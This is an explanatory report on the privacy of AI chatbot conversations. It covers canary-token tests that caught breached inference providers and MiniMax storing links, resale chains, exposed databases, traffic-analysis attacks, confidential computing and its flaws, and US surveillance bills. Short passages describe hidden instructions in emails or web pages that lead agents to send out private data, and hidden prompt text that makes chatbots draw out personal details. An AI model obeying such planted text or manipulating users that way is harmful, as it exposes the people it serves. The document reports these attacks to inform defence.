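HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, led the experiment. He also created Metasploit, a common tool for testing whether computers can withstand an attack. Moore (2026) reported on 19 November, in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, that his team planted canary tokens in prompts. A canary token is a unique fake link or credential hidden in data, so that any use of it reveals that somebody has read the data.

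Between July and November the team sent nearly two million such prompts to widely used AI services. The method, which KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes, had three steps:

1. The team created secrets that no legitimate system would ever use, such as a web address or a key to an account with Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action.
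2. It put each secret in a single prompt and recorded the model, the route and the privacy setting.
3. When somebody opened a link or tried a key, the team knew that a person or a program had read that prompt, and it could look up how the prompt had travelled.

The team also mapped the companies that the requests passed through. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. Slightly faulty requests also helped identify the companies, because each company on a route tends to include the next one's error message in its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes like this, and several hundred passed through a system that it could not identify.

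The experiment detects only readers who try to use the planted credentials. A program that hunts for passwords will try any it finds, but an intelligence officer reading about a technician's marriage has no use for an AWS key, and a careful service would suspect a trap. The experiment can therefore prove that somebody read a prompt but not that nobody did, and it is much better at detecting thieves than spies.

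### Intruders at three providers

Dragos planted secrets in AI prompts as bait and found signs of break-ins at three inference providers. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*.

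In the largest case, the team sent about 200 AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each in its own request, and the attackers got all of them. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the intruder was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems, though nobody has published a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, zero data retention would not have protected customers who had asked for it, because the theft happened before the provider had anything to delete. At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests had that setting.

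The thieves tested some keys within hours. They looked through the accounts for files and more passwords, tried to add users of their own so that they could return, and tried to switch on the AI models that Amazon rents out. KBY Technologies reports tens of thousands of such actions. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same intruder had probably got into both. This looks like crime for profit, since the intruders went after logins and computing power, but the accounts were empty and could not have recorded any other kind of behaviour.

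On 1 November the same intruder began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing and breaking into computer systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, notes that ARTEX had also featured in a spying case involving a group called Vapor Panda. The overlap is weak evidence of who was behind the thefts because attackers use ARTEX widely. About 1,400 copies of it were exposed on the internet in early November, according to McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*.

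Phala, a provider that specialises in running models on protected hardware, has reported that an attacker took over one of its servers, which was in use without its full protections, and could read requests while the machine processed them. Cornelißen reports that anyone who sent requests to a particular DeepSeek model through the router OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November may have been affected. The dates overlap with those of Dragos's largest case, but Dragos has not named its three providers.

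### The resale chain

The maker of a small app may reach its model through a router such as OpenRouter, which sends each request to one of many providers. Some routers use marketplaces where the cheapest seller wins the request, and that seller may pass it on again. Every company in the chain can see the full prompt and answer.

A marketplace seller can read customers' requests by switching on logging. Dragos found sellers who offered models at the lowest price and collected the requests they received. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and typed each one by hand to try to log in to Dragos's servers. Customers may also be sending private text to thieves, because some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

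Customers can't always tell that they are using a marketplace. One router was forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace without disclosing it, though its operator told Dragos that it had stopped. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, according to McDaniel. Nobody has published a case of a reseller using hidden text to question users, but anyone who can add text to a prompt can change how a companion character behaves. Zhan and colleagues used this method to turn ordinary models into chatbots that drew out personal details.

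OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so people there who want to use their models buy access from relays, which hold accounts abroad and forward customers' requests. Chinese AI companies use these relays, or "transfer stations", to get round American restrictions, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The agencies were worried about companies copying the abilities of American models, not about the privacy of the relays' customers. But a relay has to read a request to forward it, and its operator can keep a copy to use or sell.

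There is some direct evidence of abuse. In April 2026, researchers led from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported on 28 paid relays, many bought through Chinese shopping sites, and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, and 17 used AWS keys the researchers had planted as bait.

China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both counter-intelligence and spying abroad, has warned Chinese developers that the relays could lead to privacy breaches and illicit trading in data (Jiang, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, 8 June 2026). The warning was meant to protect Chinese users and is not evidence that the ministry collects data from relays itself, but it shows that an intelligence service has noticed what a relay operator can see. An intelligence service could also set up its own relay, since individuals have run something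 similar from a home connection.

### MiniMax and the links

The remaining finding concerned a Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name. Between July and October, the laboratory's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that the team sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention.

The laboratory was MiniMax, the owner of the companion app Talkie. OpenRouter named it in emails to customers from 21 November, and Reuters reported on 26 November that it was the company in Dragos's study, as Le Monde Informatique noted.

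*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) describes an OpenRouter email saying that somebody or something opened the links 40 to 130 hours after the request. A filter that checked prompts as they arrived would have opened the links at once, so a delay of days suggests that MiniMax had stored the prompts. With one exception, nobody opened the links when the researcher sent the same test to other models at the same providers.

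Prompts that the team sent to American companies reselling MiniMax's models set off the same automated visits. Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake told OpenRouter that they had passed requests for MiniMax's models on to MiniMax. Novita blamed a routing fault that had sent MiniMax more requests than customers had been told to expect. Many American businesses use Chinese models, including the food delivery company DoorDash and the home rental site Airbnb, according to webindia123's *Chinese AI models raise data security concerns* (2026). This need not send anything to China if the business or its host runs its own copy of the model, but a customer usually has to rely on the host's word that it does.

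In a notice on 24 November, MiniMax replied that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them to look for threats. It accepted that some of the requests had carried the zero data retention setting. It has disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed and has deleted the stored addresses. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that, apart from the visits to the links, MiniMax found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

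This explanation is plausible for most of the visits, because security systems often open links to check for malware and the visits followed a schedule. But it means that a provider kept part of a customer's text after being asked to keep none, and that part could be a private link to a document.

One link is harder to explain because it appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, 24 days after the team sent it. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy.

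KBY Technologies takes this to mean that the full prompt was stored, but a list of extracted addresses, which MiniMax admits it kept, would have been enough. The most innocent explanation, which MiniMax has not confirmed, is that staff investigating Dragos's complaint found the link in a log and shared it with colleagues. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that attempts to download private software code mentioned in prompts to MiniMax's models began after the automated visits stopped on 22 October, and that the company did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu chat.

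OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, the individual models that a provider offers through the router. Some of the 125 had come up in the research, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It also notified customers who might be affected and began adapting the canary method for its own regular checks, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter says the tests showed no breach of its own systems. It has not said which three providers it removed or whether they are the three where Dragos found intruders.

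### Who the readers were

| What Dragos saw | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Keys from two providers in use on one rented server | One intruder had probably got into both providers | Who rented the server |
| Passwords tried by hand from a home in France | Someone read two prompts sold through a marketplace | Whether they worked for anybody else |
| Automated visits to links, days after the request | MiniMax had kept the links | Whether anyone read the rest of the prompts |
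| One link opened on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai | People there had the full link | Who they were and why they opened it |
| Attempts to download private code | Somebody had details from prompts sent to MiniMax | Who they were |
| Unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected with the links | Little, since Dragos could not confirm that anyone there opened them | Whether the traffic really came from Moscow |

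None of these observations points to an intelligence service. A network address shows where a connection appears to come from, and attackers often rent servers abroad. Feishu belongs to ByteDance but has many corporate customers, so its use does not show that ByteDance was involved.

Chinese law lets state agencies demand help from companies, so they could have asked MiniMax for its log for as long as it existed. This establishes at most that agencies had access to the log, since there is no public sign that any agency asked for it or took a copy. Links without the surrounding text would be a poor source on someone's debts or marriage, though they could be useful to an intelligence service that wanted a company's documents.

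American providers also kept links. One large provider visited a secret web address more than two months after a single request to its search service, according to Cornelißen.

### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is a company's promise about its own routine storage, not a guarantee that no copy will exist. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* explains that the promise binds only the company that receives the request. When that company forwards the text, the next one may have made a different promise or none. Providers may also make exceptions for safety. OpenRouter's documentation allows for storage on essential safety routes, and it separately allows for providers that keep prompts to prevent abuse even when the customer has refused to let them train on the text, as 송 describes.

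Those exceptions might cover some of what MiniMax did. Second-hand reports say the company linked its storage of prompts to the Chinese internet regulator's rules on reviewing content. It had told StreamLake that content review was switched on before 22 October and it turned on zero data retention afterwards. If that is right, resellers of MiniMax's models were advertising zero data retention before MiniMax had turned it on.

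The setting is also easy to confuse with others. A developer who turns off training in OpenRouter's account settings avoids providers that train on prompts, but the prompts may still go to providers that store them. Users of a companion app usually cannot change these settings, because the app's maker holds the account.

### Databases left open

Many exposures happened without a break-in or a dishonest reseller. In January 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat text and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it within about an hour of hearing from Wiz. Wiz's researchers thought others had probably found it too, because it was so easy to find.

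Similar mistakes have followed at companies large and small:

| Service | Reported | What was open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, chat assistant | January 2025 | More than a million log entries, some with chat text |
| Chattee and GiMe Chat, companion apps | October 2025 | 43 million messages and over 600,000 pictures and videos from about 400,000 users |
| Chat & Ask AI, an app that resells access to other companies' models | January 2026 | About 300 million messages from more than 25 million users |
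| Bondu, a talking toy for children | January 2026 | About 50,000 conversations |
| 302.ai, a service that combines many AI models | October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs |

The news site Cybernews found the Chattee and GiMe Chat data, which came from one Hong Kong developer. It contained network addresses and device identifiers but no names. Data brokers also hold some kinds of identifiers, so if the apps used one of those, someone who bought the brokers' data might be able to match messages to a person's movements. Two researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to Bondu's portal and read what children had told their toys.

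Cybernews also found the 302.ai files, in an open Microsoft cloud store. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the chat logs contained personal information and that Cybernews did not confirm any malicious access. Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) gives a slightly higher number of files. Researchers usually discover these stores by scanning the internet, and any intelligence service can do the same. It would leave few traces, and perhaps none if the owner kept no records of visitors. An open store therefore shows that a service could have copied the conversations, but not whether one did.

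Together AI, another inference provider, exposed stored prompts through a mistake by an AI coding agent. While working on software that Together publishes openly, the agent included a credential for the company's private files. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts, then tested the passwords and keys found in them, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Most of the affected requests dated from four days in June and July 2026. Together has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts. That setting would probably have protected customers in this case, because the outsider could only take what the company had saved.

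In 2024, an intruder stole users' prompts from the companion site Muah.AI, along with about 1.9 million email addresses. Some of the addresses contained people's real names, so prompts could be linked to named people. An intelligence service with a list of a laboratory's staff could search a file like that in seconds.

Flaws in the apps themselves can also expose conversations. Oversecured, a mobile app security company, examined popular Android companion apps and found serious flaws in many of them, including some that could expose conversations. Such flaws include cloud credentials left in an app's code, where anyone who unpacks the app can read them and may gain access to the company's whole data store. Another is a chat screen that runs scripts from outside the app. This usually exposes one user at a time, which may suit an intelligence service targeting one person. Oversecured described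 what an attacker could do and did not report that anyone had done it.

Stealing one person's account is often easier than intercepting their conversations. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins on more than 100,000 devices infected with password-stealing software, and criminals were selling such records. A login gives access to the whole chat history and anything the assistant has saved about the user, unless the account also requires a second step such as a code. Governments can also infect a phone with commercial spyware, which reads the screen, where encryption does not protect the conversation.

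### What encrypted traffic gives away

Someone who can only watch the network sees encrypted data, but the size and timing of the packets can still hint at the subject of a conversation. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and most assistants send each token to the user straight away. Encryption hides the letters but not how many there are, so a long token makes a slightly larger packet than a short one. The pauses between packets also vary. Packet sizes and pauses together give each answer a pattern, and answers on the same subject tend to have similar patterns.

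In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used token lengths to guess the wording of assistants' answers. Their system reconstructed 29% of the answers accurately and worked out the topic of 55%. Several companies then changed how they sent text.

In November 2025 Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft published an attack called Whisper Leak, which still worked when a company sent several tokens at once. It tries only to recognise a conversation's topic. The researchers chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of a question about it. They sent these and about 11,700 unrelated questions to 28 models from large providers, and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets that came back. They then trained software to use these recordings to tell the two groups of questions apart. For many of the models, it scored above 98% on a standard measure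 where 100% means finding every target with no false alarms.

An observer on a real network would see far more unrelated conversations, so the researchers also estimated how the software would perform if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. For many models, they could set the software strictly enough that every conversation it flagged was on the topic, but it then caught only 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic. A patient observer might accept this, since the software would have several chances to detect someone who returns to the subject.

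Even if the software had made no mistake on any of the 11,700 unrelated questions, its true error rate could be as high as one in 4,000. Among ten million users with one conversation each, that would mean up to 2,500 false alarms. If 100 of those users were discussing the topic, the software would find between 5 and 20 of them. The researchers expected longer conversations and more training data to improve the results, but their test conditions were cleaner than those of a phone on a busy mobile network.

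The observer has to choose the topic in advance and collect examples of it. This suits a government that wants to know who is asking about protests or a banned religion, but it is much less useful for learning something unexpected about one person. The observer must also be able to see individual packets. An internet provider, someone on the same wifi or an agency tapping a cable can do this, and Russia's FSB has this kind of access to the country's networks through SORM. The netflow records that the NSA bought would usually be too coarse, because they normally lack the size of each packet.

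Several companies responded after Microsoft told them about the attack. OpenAI, and then Microsoft's cloud service, began adding a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of an answer, which hides its true length. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also introduced protections. Microsoft tested its fix and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk on its cloud service. In their paper, McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in larger groups, and adding fake packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

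Padding added by the company that runs the model may not protect the user of a companion app. It covers the answer on its way from the model to the app maker's servers, which often remove the padding and send the answer on to the phone in a new stream. The user's internet company might still see the revealing pattern unless the app maker adds padding too.

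## Which technical measures keep conversations out of reach?

Padding hides the pattern of encrypted traffic, but the companies that receive it can still read the conversation. The strongest measures leave those companies little or nothing to read, and the most effective of these is for a user to run a model on her own computer.

### Running a model at home

DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) of some of their models. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer with a free program such as Ollama or llama.cpp. The prompts, answers and log then stay on that computer.

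The main obstacle to running a model at home is memory, because the computer has to hold nearly all the weights in fast memory to answer at a reasonable speed. Home users often choose versions that save memory by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which slightly lowers quality.

| Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits each | What can run it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | A recent laptop or an expensive phone |
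| 32 billion | 16 GB | A desktop with a good graphics card |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation with 64 GB of memory |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek's R1) | About 336 GB | A server with several graphics cards |

Smaller models are also less capable. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. On a hard American school mathematics competition, the full model solved about 80% of the problems, a version with 14 billion weights about 70%, and one with 1.5 billion about 29%. Small models have improved since then, but so have large ones. The gap probably matters less to someone who wants sympathy than to someone checking a proof.

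A Chinese model running on a user's own computer does not by itself send conversations to China. The model file contains only numbers, which separate software combines with the prompt to compute the next token. That arithmetic cannot open a network connection. In its notice on foreign apps, the FBI wrote that running a model locally "may prevent data transfer to China".

A model run on the user's own computer could still leak conversations. Some older file formats can carry executable code alongside the weights, which is why Meta loads only weights on its protected servers. The program that runs the model could also send data out, as could an agent that acts on the model's output, for example by opening a web address with private text in it. Disconnecting the computer from the internet prevents all of these leaks.

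The log still exists, so police can seize the computer, spyware can read the screen, and an automatic backup can copy the files to a cloud company. A business that runs a model for its staff on a rented server also has to trust the firm that owns the server.

### How a server can answer without its operator reading the question

Cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but they are far too slow for large models. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) reports that current privacy techniques either reduce quality or are several orders of magnitude slower. At a thousandfold slowdown, a five-second answer would take 83 minutes.

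Confidential computing is fast enough. It means running a program inside protected hardware so that even the server's operator should not be able to read the data. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment or enclave. If the woman's companion app used it, a message would travel roughly like this:

1. The company computes a fingerprint of each program it will run, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. It enters the fingerprint in a public log from which it cannot quietly remove anything.
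2. When a server starts, its processor takes the fingerprint of the software it loads. That software creates a pair of keys, a public one for locking messages and a private one for unlocking them, which never leaves the protected memory.
3. Her phone sends the server a random number. The processor returns a report containing the fingerprint, the public key and the random number, and signs it with a key unique to that chip. This proof of which program is running is called remote attestation.
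4. The phone checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the number is the one it sent, and that the fingerprint is in the public log. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The phone encrypts her message so that only that server's protected software can read it, and sends it through a relay belonging to another company. The relay sees her network address but not the message. The chat company receives the encrypted message without her address.
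6. The software decrypts the message inside the protected area and the model answers it. An administrator who copies the server's main memory gets scrambled data. The software encrypts the answer for her phone and then erases the conversation.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is harmless. If the published program copied messages to a ministry, it would still pass every check. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine the program.

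### Four services that use it

| Service | What it is for | Hardware | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Siri and other Apple features | Apple's chips and, since 2026, Google servers with Intel and NVIDIA chips | The software of every version in use |
| Google's Private AI Compute | AI features on phones | Google's own AI chips and AMD processors | An outside firm has reviewed parts of it |
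| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp summaries, writing help and private chats with Meta AI | AMD and NVIDIA chips | The programs, for approved researchers, but not the model or its standing instructions |
| Confer | A separate chat assistant | Protected servers | The server's code |

Apple announced its system in 2024. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes the software within 90 days of logging its fingerprint. Outsiders may therefore know about a new version for up to 90 days before they can inspect it. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general logging tool, so an engineer fixing a fault should not be able to copy a message by accident.

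In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the phone will trust only software that Apple has approved, and that the most sensitive parts need proof from at least two independent chip suppliers. A key stolen from one supplier should therefore not be enough to fake a server.

Google's equivalent dates from November 2025. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed it over 100 person-days, excluding the phone apps and the part built on AMD processors. It found that the timing of traffic through the relay could unmask users under certain conditions. Google considers the risk low because so many people use the system at once, according to The Hacker News (2025). Unmasking would reveal who sent a request, but not its contents.

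Meta went further in May 2026 by putting whole conversations inside the enclave. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe its Incognito Chat, which handles only text and does not keep the conversation after the user leaves. They call it the first real deployment of what Christakis had named "Sealed Mode", in which a provider builds limits on its own access into the system instead of relying on a promise.

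Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows how easily small mistakes can defeat such a design. The security firm found 28 problems before launch, eight of them serious. In one, the servers loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint, so a Meta insider could have used a setting to add code that copied every message, and phones would still have received a valid report. In another, the report contained no random number from the phone, so anyone who had once broken into a server could have replayed its report from a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed all the serious problems, including these two, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

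Two gaps in Meta's system are deliberate. The company logs the fingerprints of its system prompts but keeps the text private, so outsiders can tell that the instructions have changed but not how. The text matters because a system prompt can be enough to make a model draw out personal details. Web searches also leave the enclave in readable form. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) describes a limit of five searches per prompt and 100 characters per search, and Meta does not attach the user's identity. A search as revealing as "can I hide sleeping pills from my employer at a naval base" would still fit. Users can see the searches and turn them off.

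Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, created Confer. According to heise online's *Confer*, the user's device creates and keeps the encryption keys, so Confer cannot read the conversations. The model still has to run on a server, so Confer also uses an enclave. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that people with the right skills can check the server's code. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes a March 2026 statement in which Marlinspike said he would also bring the technology to Meta AI while Confer stayed independent.

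Other services advertise private inference on weaker grounds. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* examined the chat service Venice and found that its gateway assembled its code at start-up instead of running one fixed, fingerprinted program. Someone might also have added a key for remote administrator access, which the attestation would not reveal. Bednar still thought the attestation gave users much more evidence than an ordinary privacy promise.

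### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that undermined the protected hardware of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. These processors encrypt main memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted bytes. The researchers put a small device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted bytes while the processor signed a report. They then recovered the signing key by matching those bytes against values they had worked out in advance. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

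With the key, they could make any computer pass as a protected server. They ran AI software with no protection, and it also passed NVIDIA's check.

Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker needs physical access to a server and control of its operating system. But an intelligence service could buy its own server, extract the key in a laboratory and use it to impersonate the chat company, if the service could also divert the traffic. Phones can guard against this by accepting only processors that the company has listed as being in its own buildings. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and Apple and Meta record which machines belong to their systems.

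A list doesn't help if the person with the device works in the data centre. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that its technology isn't meant to prevent such physical attacks, and Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. An Ars Technica article carried by Wombatech (2025) said it is unclear whether a government could make a service attack its own enclaves. Confidential computing therefore protects better against outsiders and curious staff than against an operator who cooperates with a state.

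Apple tries to make even that kind of attack unrewarding. It photographs server components in high resolution, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and designs the system so that nobody can route a particular person's messages to a particular server.

Suppose a companion app used this design with 1,000 servers, and an agency had tampered with one of them. If the woman sends 300 messages a month and each goes to a random server, the chance that at least one reaches the bad server is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. That one message could reveal a whole evening's conversation, because each request includes the earlier messages. But it would arrive without her name, and if 10 million users each sent ten messages a day, it would be among about 100,000 that the server received that day. The agency could search them cheaply with a model, but it could not direct her messages to that server. Tampering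 with more servers would improve its chances, but also make the tampering more likely to be discovered.

Some attacks need no physical access. The timeline on Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a software-only attack on AMD's system from 2023, and a flaw Google found in 2025 in how AMD's processors check their own updates. Manufacturers can usually patch such flaws, so a phone must also check that the server has the patches. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp had been accepting the server's reported patch status without verifying it.

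Nobody had reported a real-world use of the TEE.fail attack when it became public, according to The Hacker News (2025). Stealing a database that has no password is much easier than carrying out this attack, and an enclave that stores nothing leaves no such database to steal.

### Agents carry data out again

An enclave protects text only while it stays inside, and agents have to send information out. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green gives the example of an agent arranging a business dinner. The agent reads the user's messages to learn who is free and who has an allergy. It might then send thirty facts about the guests, perhaps including one guest's affair, to an outside search model, even with the hardware working perfectly.

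An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or web page that tell an agent to send back private data, and even the best models still sometimes follow them. An intelligence service could try this on a particular person with a single email. OpenAI responded in June 2026 with a mode that stops ChatGPT from searching the web.

Green's last concern is that a government could require an agent's maker to have it report suspicious behaviour, since the agent can read everything and send messages. He argues that no cryptography prevents this, because the agent would be doing what its maker had programmed it to do.

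### Measures that leave the text readable

Some services, including the assistant from the Swiss email company Proton, encrypt stored chats with a key that only the user holds. But a commenter in the forum discussion *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* pointed out that Proton uses no enclave, so it could see the text before encrypting it. The encryption therefore protects past conversations from a thief or a court, but doesn't stop the company from copying new ones.

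Private or temporary chat modes keep a conversation out of the user's history, but the company still receives readable text. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's temporary chats for up to 30 days, and a court can demand them during that time, as Christakis and Swire note. These modes also stopped nearly all the tracking that Jazlan and colleagues observed.

Deletion and short retention reduce how much can be taken. If a person has used an app steadily for two years, a company that keeps only 30 days of messages holds about 4% of what they have written. Neither measure stops someone who copies messages as they arrive. Zero data retention also fails if one company handling the data ignores it, as MiniMax's stored links showed.

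App makers can remove advertising and analytics SDKs. Users can remove browser extensions and turn off connections they no longer need, which software usually lists under a heading such as "Integrations" or "Linked Apps". EFF recommends checking these often, because an add-on's privacy practices may differ from those of the program it extends.

Software on the phone could also remove names before sending a message. In the woman's case, it would remove "Tom" but leave the ferry, the Scottish exams and the scarce qualification. Commercial anonymisation software had the same weakness in Staab and colleagues' tests. Changing the other details as well would hide her better, but the assistant might then give advice about the wrong country's schools.

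Padding protects conversations only from people watching the network. Planted secrets, such as Dragos's canary tokens, can show customers which providers to leave, but they don't block access to conversations.

### Which route each measure closes

The table shows what each measure does on its own. "Weakens" covers a wide range, from removing nearly everything to removing a little.

| Measure | Purchase | Legal compulsion | Ownership | Theft |
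|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on one's own computer | Stops | Weakens | Stops | Weakens |
| Confidential computing, in an app without trackers | Stops | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Stored chats encrypted with the user's key | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Private chats, deletion, short retention | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| Removing trackers, SDKs and extensions | Weakens | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Weakens |
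| Stripping names before sending | Weakens | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Weakens |
| Padding network traffic | Leaves untouched | Weakens | Leaves untouched | Weakens |
| Planted secrets | Weakens | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Weakens |

Running a model locally makes compulsion and theft harder but doesn't prevent them, because an agency can still target the user's own computer. It must first find out who she is, though, and doing this for ten million people would be expensive.

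Confidential computing stops governments from buying conversations only if the app has no trackers, because an SDK can copy the text on the phone before encryption. It also makes it harder, but not impossible, to get conversations by owning the app. The owner cannot secretly read what is on the servers, and phones will refuse server software whose fingerprint is missing from the log. But the owner usually writes the phone app too, and an update could send a second copy elsewhere or skip the checks. A government could order the same change. Independent researchers may notice an altered app, especially if everyone receives it, whereas nobody outside the company would notice an employee searching an ordinary database.

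Short retention limits how many past chats a new owner of an app can get. If chats are deleted after a month, whoever buys the app in bankruptcy gets a month of them instead of years. It does not constrain the current owner, who can stop deleting them.

Stripping names does not protect conversations from legal orders, because an order usually starts from an account and the company already knows whose account it is. It does help if a thief gets the text without the account details, or if a broker sells it that way. Padding makes compulsion less effective, because some governments, including Russia's, require phone and internet companies to let them watch the network. It makes no difference to what governments can buy, since the connection records on sale are normally too coarse to reveal a topic.

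Planted secrets make it harder for governments to buy conversations, because they can expose a broker's customer who resells data against the rules. They don't stop an app's owner or an agency with a court order, since either can read a conversation without using the planted secret.

### What providers give up

A company that cannot read conversations cannot check them for abuse in the usual way. Meta runs its safety filters inside the enclave, where they can make the model refuse a request or temporarily block someone who keeps trying. Meta never sees the refusal, and its staff can review a conversation only if the user reports it.

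With strong protection, nobody at the company could refer a user to the police over a threat like the one in Florida, or notice a covert operator's status reports. Most of the public evidence that people working for states use ChatGPT exists because OpenAI could read what they typed. Strong protection would remove this source of evidence along with the risk to everyone else.

Holding no record of conversations helps Meta defend itself against lawsuits, according to Christakis and Swire. People who sue chatbot companies often claim that the company knew about a danger, which is harder to argue when the company has no record of the conversation. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed the product better.

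Meta also loses training data. Christakis and Swire expect it to rely on public and licensed text, synthetic data and conversations that users choose to report. Improvements that depend on seeing how people use an assistant will probably come more slowly.

Incognito Chat also has no memory of earlier sessions, because Meta's servers retain nothing between them. The same limit would be a serious loss for companion apps, whose users come back because the character remembers them. The phone could store the memory and send the relevant parts with each request, much as WhatsApp already sends the earlier part of a conversation, but Meta has not offered this for Incognito Chat.

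Advertising depends on knowing what people discuss, and a company can't learn that from text it can't read. Meta has not said this explicitly, but Christakis and Swire think it follows from the design. Meta can afford this in one feature of one app because it earns money elsewhere. Five days before it announced Incognito Chat, it ended the optional end-to-end encryption of Instagram's direct messages, saying few people had used it.

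A small company without adverts has to charge its users. According to a forum thread titled *Confer*, the service of that name limits free users to 20 messages a day and charges about $34 a month for full membership. OpenAI charges $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus.

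## Which laws limit the flow, and do they work?

Few chat companies will voluntarily stop reading conversations, because they use the text for training, advertising and safety checks. For most users, any limit on who else gets the text therefore has to come from the law.

### Purchases by a government's own agencies

No American statute generally stops a federal agency from buying personal data that it would need a judge's approval to demand. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have restricted such purchases. The House passed it by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Project On Government Oversight's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, a campaign fact sheet, lists three bills in the current Congress based on the same idea.

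| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Government Surveillance Reform Act (H.R. 7901) | Ban the purchases, require warrants for chatbot records and renew Section 702 until April 2030 | In House committees since 12 March 2026 |
| Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act (H.R. 7816) | Ban the purchases and reform Section 702 | In House committee since 5 March 2026 |
| SAFE Act (S. 3893) | Ban the purchases and require a court order to read Americans' messages collected under Section 702 | Introduced in the Senate |

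None of the three bills has become law, and all will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The dates for the two House bills come from BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026) and its record of H.R. 7901.

The broadest of these laws is the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. It defines personal data as anything linked, or reasonably linkable, to a person or to a device in their household, including "anonymised" data that somebody could link by combining it with other records. This would clearly cover conversation logs, as well as most chat text that a broker had stripped of names. Its ban on buying such data applies to any seller outside government, so a federal police agency could not get round it by paying the chat company instead of a broker. The agency also could not take the data from another agency that had bought it, or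 use it as evidence.

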